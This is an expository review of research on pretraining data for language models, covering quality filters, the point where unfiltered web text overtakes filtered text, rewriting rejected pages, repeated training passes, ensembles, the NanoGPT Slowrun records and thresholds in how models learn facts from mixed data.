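Suppose that one type of document makes up 4% of the trusted collection and 2% of the web, and a second type makes up 1% and 0.1%. The classifier scores the second type higher because it is ten times as common in the trusted collection as on the web, while the first is only twice as common. Yet the first type makes up four times as much of the trusted collection. A document's score therefore depends on how rare its type is on the web as well as how common it is in the trusted collection.

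Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on a science benchmark generally rose as the filter tightened. But with most of the trusted collections they tried, loss on the trusted text itself fell and then rose, and with some it ended up worse than with no filter. When they divided one trusted collection into tenths by score, strict filtering helped with the highest-scoring tenth and hurt with the lowest. The revised version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that filtered web text can be better to train on than the trusted collection, even when the collection is large enough to use by itself.

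They also compared the classifier's ranking with a quality difference they created by shuffling the tokens in some share of the documents. Models trained on text with less shuffling generally did better even on the more heavily shuffled text. Models trained on text that the classifier ranked highly had no such advantage on text it ranked lower. One classifier also favoured short documents. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, had already found that very strict filtering could make a model worse on many tasks, and suspected that the filter was selecting for a poor stand-in for quality.

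A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn anything from a document. If a classifier rejects a page because it is long or written in an unusual style, any useful information on the page goes unused.

### When unfiltered text overtakes filtered text

A good filter can stop helping if training goes on long enough. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this for models that match images with captions. A popular filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million pairs. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on unfiltered data did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times and was learning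 little from it.

Mohri and colleagues tested whether the same happens with language models and raw web text. They looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach by training on a given collection for any length of time. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one, which kept the filtered versions in proportion. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the same text. The main measure was the average loss on three collections of cleaner, mostly educational or general English text, which if anything should favour the filters.

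With the smallest pool, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached this point earlier. The best result overall, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. For the smallest model, the unfiltered pool was still behind the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens of training and did not seem likely to catch up.

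The result is surprising because the English filter keeps only 28% of the pool. The rest was in another language or too garbled to identify, yet it still helped the larger models predict English. DCLM-Baseline keeps only 14 million of the pool's 670 million tokens, which may be too few to train a model well. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave that filter 100 million tokens, about seven times as many, and it still did worse.

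Larger pools make it harder for unfiltered text to win. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after these numbers of passes:

| Size of unfiltered pool | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 |

A model with 80 million parameters reached the crossing point on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach it. Whether filtering helps therefore depends on the model's size relative to the pool, and a developer with far more text than its model can absorb should still filter.

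Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, appear to have found the opposite. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better models than one pass over a RefinedWeb collection ten times as large. This held at several compute budgets, once they had strengthened weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation. But they used the same amount of compute for both collections, so the larger one got only a single pass, whereas Mohri and colleagues gave each collection as many passes as were useful. Fang and colleagues expect the larger collection to give better models when data is much scarcer than compute.

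### Why large models tolerate junk

To find the limits of this tolerance, Mohri and colleagues added junk to the 670-million-token pool. One test used strings of made-up words drawn at random from a list of 10,000. Another used real web documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

The smallest model got worse with either kind of junk. In larger models, the random strings did less harm, and in some cases almost none, while the shuffled documents became useful. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the one with the most shuffled text gave better results than the clean pool after about 11 billion tokens of training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that. The only lasting harm was in predicting the first few tokens of a document, where there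 is too little text to show whether the words will be in order.

Junk did far more damage to Allen-Zhu and Li's models, but those models were small for the amount of text they were trained on. They also could not recognise the useless biographies as junk, whereas random strings are easy to recognise.

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a very simple model. Suppose the training data mixes k tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs never overlap. A linear model of rank r can be thought of as having r slots, each of which can hold one pattern. If the patterns have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, where ρ is at most k, the lowest possible error is

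σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + unavoidable noise

The best model with r slots keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often it appears, so common junk can push out a rare but useful pattern. If three junk patterns are stronger than the one useful pattern, a model with three slots learns only junk, and it needs a fourth to learn the useful pattern too. Junk does no harm once the model has a slot for every pattern.

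This model has a threshold when there is only one useful pattern to learn. Real text contains an enormous number of patterns of different strengths, so a language model would mostly improve gradually as it grows. The calculation also assumes unlimited data and perfectly separable tasks, so it shows that large models could tolerate junk in this way but doesn't prove that they do.

### False text is the exception

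A model can learn to treat random strings as a separate kind of document. It can't easily do this with a page that looks like an encyclopedia entry and names Copenhagen as the capital of France. Mohri and colleagues expect such text to do damage at any scale, and offer a formula for when a filter would help. They assume that a well-trained model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If the right answer has share p, filtering changes the model's probability of giving it from p to

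p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where f is the share of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right text that it keeps. The filter helps if f is below 1.

If only 30% of the relevant text is right, a filter with f = 0.1, which keeps wrong text at a tenth of the rate it keeps right text, raises the model's probability of answering correctly from 30% to 81%. If 93% is right, the same filter raises it only from 93% to 99%. A very strict filter can do harm. If it keeps 1% of the right text and 2% of the wrong text, f is 2 and the probability falls from 93% to 87%.

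To see which case is more realistic, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents containing rare keywords from exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones per question. The averages were 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, and 5.89 and zero in world religions. In all four subjects they checked, p was at least 92%.

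Even if a model suddenly learned to judge perfectly which of its training text to trust, it could gain only a few percentage points on textbook facts like these, because most web text about them is already correct. However, the check was brief and covered subjects where rare terms make the relevant pages easy to find. The share of correct text may be much lower in subjects such as nutrition or investment. A keyword search also can't detect faulty reasoning, which is closer to the "subtly off" text in the original argument.

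### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

Mohri and colleagues used the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take before training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl became better than training on the RefinedWeb selection. They made one estimate with the number of passes fixed at four and another with training tokens fixed at 600 per parameter. Both gave about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for today's largest pretraining runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate given in the International AI Safety Report, developers will take nearly five years to reach that level. At 2.5x a year, they will take more than eight.

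The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two training runs are very different and nobody has tried anything close to either. Since compute is about 6ND, four passes at 10^30 FLOP imply a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters, while the 600-token rule implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes.

The projection also extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, which had 10 billion tokens. The model with 1 billion parameters used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach its crossing point on the 10-billion-token pool, less than a billionth of the projected amount. The required compute seems to grow roughly as the square of the pool size. If the true exponent were 10% higher or lower, the projected compute would change by about a factor of ten. Large pools also contain more duplicates than small samples do, and the web has gained a lot of AI-written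 text since 2022, when this collection ends.

All the models in the study were dense, meaning that they use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when trained repeatedly on the same text. They did better than dense models with the same compute on fresh text, but worse after 32 passes. This is a problem for the version of the projection with 42 passes, but also for strict filters, which leave so little text that developers have to repeat it more. In the same paper, one pass over raw web text produced a better model than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and Jha and colleagues think a moderate filter would probably beat both. Switching from dense models to mixtures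 of experts could therefore move the crossing point in either direction.

The study also covers only pretraining on text in random order. A developer could instead train on nearly everything first and save the best text for the end, which would avoid having to choose between the two collections. Rewritten and other synthetic text would probably delay the crossing point by adding to the supply of good tokens. Later training might correct unwanted behavior that a model learned from raw text, or it might work less well on such a model, but Mohri and colleagues tested neither possibility.

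The finding that training without a filter works best also applies only to the filters tested. An ideal filter could never do worse than no filter, because it could keep everything. The experiments show that existing filters discard text that a large enough model could use, and that the rest of the discarded text harms such a model less than it harms a smaller one.

### Whether anyone would notice the crossover

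If unfiltered text does overtake filtered text, the change should be almost unnoticeable at first. At the crossing point the two collections produce equally good models, so a developer that switches then gains nothing. The advantage grows only as training runs get larger. Suppose that by the time runs are ten times the size at the crossing point, using unfiltered text is equivalent to doubling the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, it would take 17 months to reach that advantage, which is worth three months of progress.

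Developers are also unlikely to go from a strict filter to none in one step. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that, even when no text is repeated, the best share of text to keep rises from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. The 30% figure is an extrapolation from smaller runs, and Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their experiments. But if the best filter loosens this gradually, developers can loosen theirs from one model to the next.

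The reason for adding poor text also suggests a gradual change. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model learns less from good text with each repetition, until another pass is worth about as much as reading poor text for the first time. A developer that adds poor text at that point is replacing one source with another of about equal value. Progress still slows, but less than it would have if the good text had run out.

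A larger jump would need a new training method that let today's models use raw text as well as much larger ones can. That would immediately put developers well past the crossing point, but the model would still have to train on the extra text. RefinedWeb keeps about 31 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, so one pass over everything takes nearly eight times as much compute as one pass over the selection. Developers that already repeat their filtered text could replace some of the repeats with new text without using more compute. Others would gain only as fast as they could pay for longer training runs.

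## Rewriting poor text and training on it repeatedly

Besides loosening the filter, a developer who runs short of good text can use a language model to rewrite the rejected pages so that a model trained on them learns more. The developer can also train many times on the pages that passed. Both methods use computing power to make up for missing text.

### From a poor page to a training document

A quality classifier would probably reject a forum post that correctly explains why a boiler keeps losing pressure if the writing is garbled and half the page is advertising. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of Washington, describes a way to make such pages usable for training.

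Nguyen and colleagues start with Common Crawl pages that have passed the RefinedWeb rules, so the worst text is already gone. For each page, Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, reasons about what the writer was trying to do and what steps that would take, then writes an improved version. A classifier scores the new versions, and the researchers keep the best tenth and mix it with the best tenth of the original pages.

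Other pipelines rewrite text into other formats. They could turn the boiler post into a Wikipedia-style passage, a set of questions and answers, or a tutorial that gives the reason for each step.

The check is the weakest part of the process, because a fluent rewrite can score well even if it misrepresents the page. *RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to stay faithful to the page. But a faithful rewrite of a false page is still false, and it no longer has the bad spelling that might have led a filter to reject it. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a page's quality score and the score of its rewrite, so the boiler post can score well once rewritten, but so can a crank's page. Even so, their models did somewhat better on tests of truthfulness when the training data included rewrites.

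### How much rewriting gains

The best-known early version is WRAP, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. A fairly small model rephrased web pages, and a new model trained on both the rephrased pages and the originals. This made pretraining more than three times faster, according to DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025).

BeyondWeb is a rewriting method from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. It needed 66 billion tokens to match a model trained on a mixture that included Nvidia's rewritten web text.

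*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader study at Meta of over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the training text was rephrased.

| Experiment | Compared with | Speed-up | Months of progress at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | Web text | over 3x | about 5 |
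| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered Common Crawl | 5x to 10x | 7 to 10 |
| BeyondWeb | Lightly filtered web text | 7.7x | 9 |
| BeyondWeb | Mixture with Nvidia's rewritten text | 2.7x | 4 |

The largest speed-ups are measured against weak baselines. DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, so its 7.7x speed-up includes the benefit of filtering. A developer that already filters and rewrites its data would get a speed-up closer to 2.7x by switching to DatologyAI's method, and possibly less, since the company had an interest in a good result.

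These speed-ups also leave out the work of rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. A rewriter with M parameters uses about 2M operations per token to read and the same again to write. When a share R of the D training tokens are rewrites, the total is

compute = 6ND + 4M × R × D

For a rewriter with 3 billion parameters, a new model with 300 billion and R = 1/3, rewriting adds only about 0.2% to the compute used for training. It can add far more if the rewriter is large and the developer discards most of what it writes. Nguyen and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite a pool of 345 billion tokens, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. By the same formula, the rewriting took about 17 times as much compute as the training. They argue that a developer can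 spread this compute over many models. That is reasonable for a large company, but it means that their result is not a compute saving in itself.

Their result does show that rejected pages contain useful material. About 82% of the rewritten documents they added came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded. Adding the rewritten documents raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tasks from 42.0 to 44.5. Doubling the pool of ordinary web text instead, with equally strict filtering, raised the score only to 42.5. Rewriting therefore had a data multiplier of at least 2x in this test.

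### Recovered information and supplied knowledge

Some of that gain may have come from the rewriter. When a page was very short or was a list of products, Llama largely made up new content. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, adding rewrites raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points, while doubling the web text raised it by 3. A rewriter with 70 billion parameters has learned a lot of exam material, and some of it could have ended up in the rewrites.

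Format also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested a set of Nvidia's text that has questions and answers after each page. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25 to 38, but the model's average on the 22 tasks rose only from 36.2 to 36.3. The question-and-answer practice had mainly helped the model on an exam made of questions.

If rewriting helps only by passing knowledge from stronger models to weaker ones, it helps the weaker models catch up but does little for the most capable model. Its developer has no stronger model to do the rewriting.

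Roberts and colleagues come closest to separating the two. In their first set of experiments, SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote pages of educational web text. SmolLM2 had learned from good collections of code and mathematics that these pages largely lacked. The largest run used 10^22 FLOP to train a model with 22 billion parameters. With rewrites making up 32% of its training data, the model's average loss on 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 without rewrites.

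A third of that improvement came from one of the 16 kinds of text, computer code. On Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of cleaned web pages, the loss changed by 0.01 or less. Much of the gain therefore probably came from SmolLM2's knowledge of code. But the new model did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds, with about a tenth of the training compute, so it was not limited to SmolLM2's level of ability.

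In the second set, they removed most of the outside knowledge. They trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens, giving it as many parameters as the model they planned to train next. They then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, which added a little outside knowledge. The rewriter rephrased the same 5 billion tokens, and they trained a new model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model had a lower loss than the best model trained on the originals alone.

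Rewriting can therefore help a model learn more from a text even when the rewriter can add almost no outside information. But on general question answering, training on the originals alone gave better results until the compute budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes over them. Rewrites also helped less when the original pages came from the DCLM collection.

Other evidence suggests that the rewriter's knowledge is often unimportant. *BeyondWeb* reports only marginal gains from using rewriters with more than 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues saw no consistent benefit beyond about 8 billion. DatologyAI also found that a model's summaries of web pages worked as well as training data as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model wrote from a list of topics.

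If making a rewriter larger than a few billion parameters doesn't further improve the data it produces, a sudden improvement in the best models would not make rephrased text suddenly better. However, these experiments tested rewriters that change a page's style and layout. Larger models might still produce better data if the task were to find and correct mistakes in a page's argument.

### How much rewritten text a model can use

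Rewrites work best when mixed with original text. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and their fitted curves predict that large models would do worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3-billion-parameter models scored 31.7 when trained on rewrites alone and 36.2 on original pages alone. An even mixture scored 36.4, and a mixture of 60% originals and 40% rewrites scored 37.5.

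One likely reason is that rewrites are less varied, because a rewriter tends to replace many unusual ways of writing with a few standard ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted the different pairs of neighbouring words in samples of each kind of text and found the most in the original pages.

Researchers also worry about model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of this with rephrased pages, but they did see signs of it when a model wrote textbooks using web pages only for ideas. Models trained on those textbooks alone did much worse, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook ordinary web text only after about 20 billion tokens. The study covered a single round of rewriting, so it doesn't show what would happen if each model rewrote the text for the next over many generations.

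Roberts and colleagues describe the best mixture with a scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

The constant E of the ordinary law becomes E(R), which depends on the share of rewrites. One part of E(R) rises as original text disappears from the mixture, and another falls as the share of rewrites grows, so loss is usually lowest at an intermediate share. F is a penalty for repeating the original text. Fitted to small runs, the law predicted that 32% would be the best share at 10^22 FLOP. Of the four shares then tested at that scale, 32% was the best, and the loss was within 1.1% of the prediction.

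According to this law, the best share for general text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, partly because the compute needed for rewriting shrinks relative to the compute needed for training. In the experiments with only 5 billion tokens, the best share for the largest model rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold. Neither case has a threshold. A developer that is slightly off the best share does slightly worse, and the best share moves slowly as models grow.

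Developers also already use rewriting. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported using it or benefiting from it by 2025. Much of the first large gain from rewriting is therefore already part of the ordinary trend in AI capability.

### What a repeated token is worth

A developer can train on the same pages again instead of rewriting them. In the first few passes, the model learns patterns that also hold in new text. In later passes, it increasingly learns the pages' exact wording and patterns that occur in them only by chance. Its loss keeps falling on the training text but eventually starts to rise on new text, which is called overfitting.

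Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. They trained a model for several passes over U tokens, D tokens in all counting repeats, and then found the amount of fresh text, F, that gave the same loss in a single pass. The average value of a repeated token is

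(F − U) / (D − U)

A value of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they are worthless. The value was between 0.87 and 1.02 for a second pass. For four passes over 1 billion tokens, it was 0.81 in a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 in a model with 1 billion parameters, so the four passes were worth 3.4 billion fresh tokens to the small model and 2.8 billion to the large one.

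The average value falls to one half after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

which is about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The harm from repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, was roughly proportional to (passes − 1) × N/U. Larger models therefore suffer more when the collection stays the same size. On a fixed collection, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

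How a developer repeats the text matters too. Repeating one part of the collection several times before moving to the next worked much worse than making full passes over the whole collection. Less varied text lost its value faster with repetition, so repetitive web pages are poor candidates for extra passes.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports the same pattern with 10 million to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text reached its lowest point after 9 to 14 passes and then rose. So with ordinary training, a developer can't keep using more compute to make up for having less text. Chai and Xiong's fitted curves suggest that, for a fixed collection of text, a larger model and more passes both make the result worse beyond some point.

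### Stronger regularization and averaged models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far a developer with unlimited compute could get past that point. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted more.

Their first change was stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Training keeps strengthening patterns that recur throughout the text, but it strengthens a quirk of a single page less, so the quirk fades. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this change, larger models again performed consistently better than smaller ones.

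The second change was to train an ensemble, which is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model starts from different random values and reads the text in a different order, so each makes some mistakes that the others don't. Yang and colleagues analysed this in a simplified setting where the error of an ensemble of k models is

shared error + individual error / k

Averaging can't remove the shared error, which comes from the limits of the data. But averaging eight models leaves only an eighth of the individual error, which comes from random differences between training runs. In their analysis, individual error is the part that keeps growing during long training, so an ensemble can benefit from more passes over the data than one model can. In their language-model experiments, four averaged models did clearly better than a single model twice as wide with the same total compute.

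Kim and colleagues expressed their gains as data multipliers over the standard method:

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Best result measured | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09x | 2.29x |
| An ensemble of such models | 3.75x | 5.17x |

The widely quoted 5.17x is the estimated limit for infinitely many models of infinite size. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached 3.75x.

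An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use, because every model has to run for every answer. Distillation reduces this by training one model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. This model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of its advantage. Even text from a single model could improve a successor of the same size, as long as the original text stayed in the mixture. This is further evidence that training on a model's writing doesn't automatically make the next model worse.

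The largest multiplier came from mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, with the settings of an earlier study, scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency.

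Part of that gain came from fixing poor settings. On the 4 billion tokens, a single model with the earlier settings scored 30.6%, and smaller batches alone raised this to 34.5%. A better-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might have scored well above 39.2%, which would lower the multiplier. Still, such a large saving on text that developers care about is encouraging.

### The Slowrun record

The NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest launched by the AI research lab Q Labs in late February 2026, shows what happened when more people began working on this problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of filtered web text and try to reach the lowest loss on held-out text. One category has almost no limit on computing time, and Q Labs (2026) keeps a dated list of records.

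Q Labs put the data multiplier at 2.4x at launch, 5.5x within days and 8x by 9 March. It announced 10x on 19 March, in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). The table shows some of the records behind these figures. The compute column gives multiples of the compute a standard small model uses for one pass over the text, calculated from the running times.

| Date | Main change | Loss | Compute | Data multiplier |
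|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model with strong regularization | 3.402 | 80 | 2.4x |
| 27 February | Eight models averaged | 3.264 | 670 | |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 1,600 | about 8x |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | 8,800 | 10x |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 27,000 | about 12x |

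The multiplier grew fourfold in three weeks, but much of that growth came from known ideas and far more compute. A third of the fall in loss up to April happened on the second day, when Q Labs averaged eight models, an idea Kim and colleagues had published five months earlier.

A second category limits each run to one hour on a single machine, so entrants can't add compute. In two months, 19 improvements lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, none by more than 0.027. On 2 March an ensemble took almost seven hours to reach a loss of 3.218, and by 13 April a one-hour run reached 3.214. A sevenfold saving in compute in six weeks would be worth more than eight months of ordinary progress if it held for the largest models. But the saving came from many small changes, and the seven-hour run had not been designed to save time.

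Progress then slowed. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to build an ensemble with less compute. Instead of training every model from scratch, it saves a copy of the same model after every two passes. It then raises the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so that the model leaves its current solution and settles on a different one. After the first few copies, each new one learns partly from the predictions of the copy before it. The method uses a small held-out sample to set each copy's weight in the final average.

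This method needed only about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256, a saving of 4.6x. But increasing the compute nearly fourfold, from 256 passes to 960, raised the data multiplier by less than a tenth, from about 12x to 12.9x.

Q Labs had hoped to reach 100x by the end of 2026. The newest published figure appears to be the 12.9x from June, almost a factor of eight short. A new idea could restart rapid progress, but so far the easy gains seem to have come quickly and been followed by diminishing returns.

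The loss figures may also make the later records look better than they are, because entrants keep choosing whatever does best on the same held-out text. Mandal and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of science and common-sense questions. The average data multiplier there was 16x, so the gain was not only an effect of that text.

### From 100 million tokens to a frontier run

A 10x data multiplier is much more useful to a developer who is running out of text than to one who is short of compute. If enough text were available, one pass over ten times as much would take ten times the compute of one pass over the original text, or a hundred times if the model also had to be ten times larger. The March record took about 8,800 times as much. The method therefore uses far more compute than ordinary training for the same gain, and it makes sense only when there is no more suitable text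 to buy, collect or rewrite.

Developers cannot yet copy the whole recipe at the frontier. The Slowrun models in *q0* have 1.8 billion parameters for 100 million tokens, or 18 parameters per token. At the same ratio, the 31 trillion tokens that RefinedWeb keeps would require a model with about 560 trillion parameters. A single pass would take 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times Mohri and colleagues' figure for today's largest pretraining runs. Training for 256 passes would take about 50,000 times that figure. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers would need more than six years to reach that amount.

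Large models may also have less to gain. Strong regularization and ensembles help most when a model has many more parameters than training tokens, because that is when it overfits most. Developers usually train large models on many tokens per parameter. By Chai and Xiong's formula, ordinary repetition stays useful for longer in such models, so a better method has less room to improve on it.

Kim and colleagues found that their data multiplier stayed above 5x from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest it would persist with more data. But 31 trillion tokens is almost 20,000 times as much as their largest dataset, and they call this part of their analysis preliminary. Q Labs likewise describes the effect of scale as an open question.

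Some of the techniques could spread quickly. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that became known through a similar contest with small models, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Stronger weight decay needs no extra compute, and a developer with spare compute could train two or four models and distil them into one. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year and pretraining compute by 4x, so the incentive to use such techniques gets stronger every year. Developers would probably respond by adding models and passes over the data a few at a time.

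A faster change is more plausible in subjects where good text is scarce, such as a specialised branch of medicine or a company's internal records. A developer today has enough computing power to make hundreds of passes over such a small amount of text. In the mathematics experiment, an ensemble of four models beat the model trained on 73 billion tokens. If each of the four made no more than four passes over its 4 billion tokens, the ensemble took less computation to train than that single model. A developer could make a gain like this within weeks of deciding to try, but it would affect one subject at a time.

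Better methods for training repeatedly on good text would also reduce the value of poor text. If they made the twentieth pass over good pages as useful as the fourth, a developer could go longer without using the rejected pages. Progress in rewriting, however, makes those pages worth using sooner.

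## Thresholds in what a model learns from mixed data

Better filtering, rewriting and repetition mostly lower a model's average loss smoothly, but a single skill can improve much more abruptly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed a set of facts into web text and found that a modest change in the mixture could take a model from recalling almost none of the facts to recalling most of them (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). This is the best experimental evidence that better use of existing data can produce a sudden gain.

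### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues invented biographies similar to those Allen-Zhu and Li used, mixed them with web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested recall by giving a model the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it produced exactly the right city. Guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time.

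The table shows recall after 32 billion tokens of training. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of those tokens.

| Mixing ratio | 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies | 410 million parameters, 1.28 million biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.35 | 28% | |
| 0.4 | 40% | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 58% | |

The figures for the smaller model are averages of three runs, which differed by only a few percentage points. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same pattern in shorter runs with fewer biographies. When the researchers held the ratio fixed and varied the model's size, recall stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%.

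Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, even though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Above a ratio of about 0.4, the training needed to reach a given level of recall was roughly inversely proportional to the ratio. Below 0.4, it grew much faster as the ratio fell. At 0.25, it was more than twice the amount predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

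### How limited capacity creates a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as able to hold M bits of information. Training fills this capacity with whatever lowers the average loss most. Web text contains some very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, so each additional bit used on it lowers the loss by less than the last. In the biographies, however, every fact appears equally often, so learning the thousandth fact lowers the loss as much as learning the first.

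Suppose that the model spends m bits on web text and the rest on biographies, which contain H bits in total. If loss on web text follows a power law, the average loss on the mixture is

(1 − r) × A × m^(−α) + r × p × (H − (M − m)) + a constant

where p is how often any one fact comes up within the biographies, and A and α describe the web text. Moving one bit from web text to biographies lowers the second term by r × p. It raises the first term by (1 − r) × αA/m^(α+1). A model that has spent everything on web text, so that m = M, gains from storing its first biographical fact only if r × p is the larger of the two. The threshold is therefore where

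r / (1 − r) = αA / (p × M^(α+1))

For small ratios, r / (1 − r) is almost equal to r, so the threshold ratio is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), as in the paper.

For example, if α is 0.283, the value that Gu and colleagues measured for their web text, a model with a threshold of 30% has an r / (1 − r) of 0.43. Doubling the model's capacity divides this ratio by 2^1.283, or 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 15%. A model with ten times the original capacity has a threshold of about 2%.

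The formula also shows why the change is so abrupt. The 1.28 million biographies contain roughly 58 million bits, while a model with 410 million parameters can store about 820 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, so storing every biography would take only 7% of its capacity. By the formula, raising the ratio from 30% to 32% would take the model from storing none of them to storing all of them. Real transitions are wider, as the smaller model's steady climb from 0.3 to 0.45 shows. This may be because learning is very slow just above the threshold, and the formula assumes that training has finished.

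To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies, and measured the frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as model size increased, with a power-law exponent of −1.15, reasonably close to the predicted −1.28.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests why longer training does not overcome the limit. The researchers inserted invented tasks into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In the smaller ones, updates from common text tended to undo what the model had just learned about a rare task before the next example arrived, so it kept starting again. The model also learned a task less well when the researchers grouped the same number of examples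 into larger, less frequent batches.

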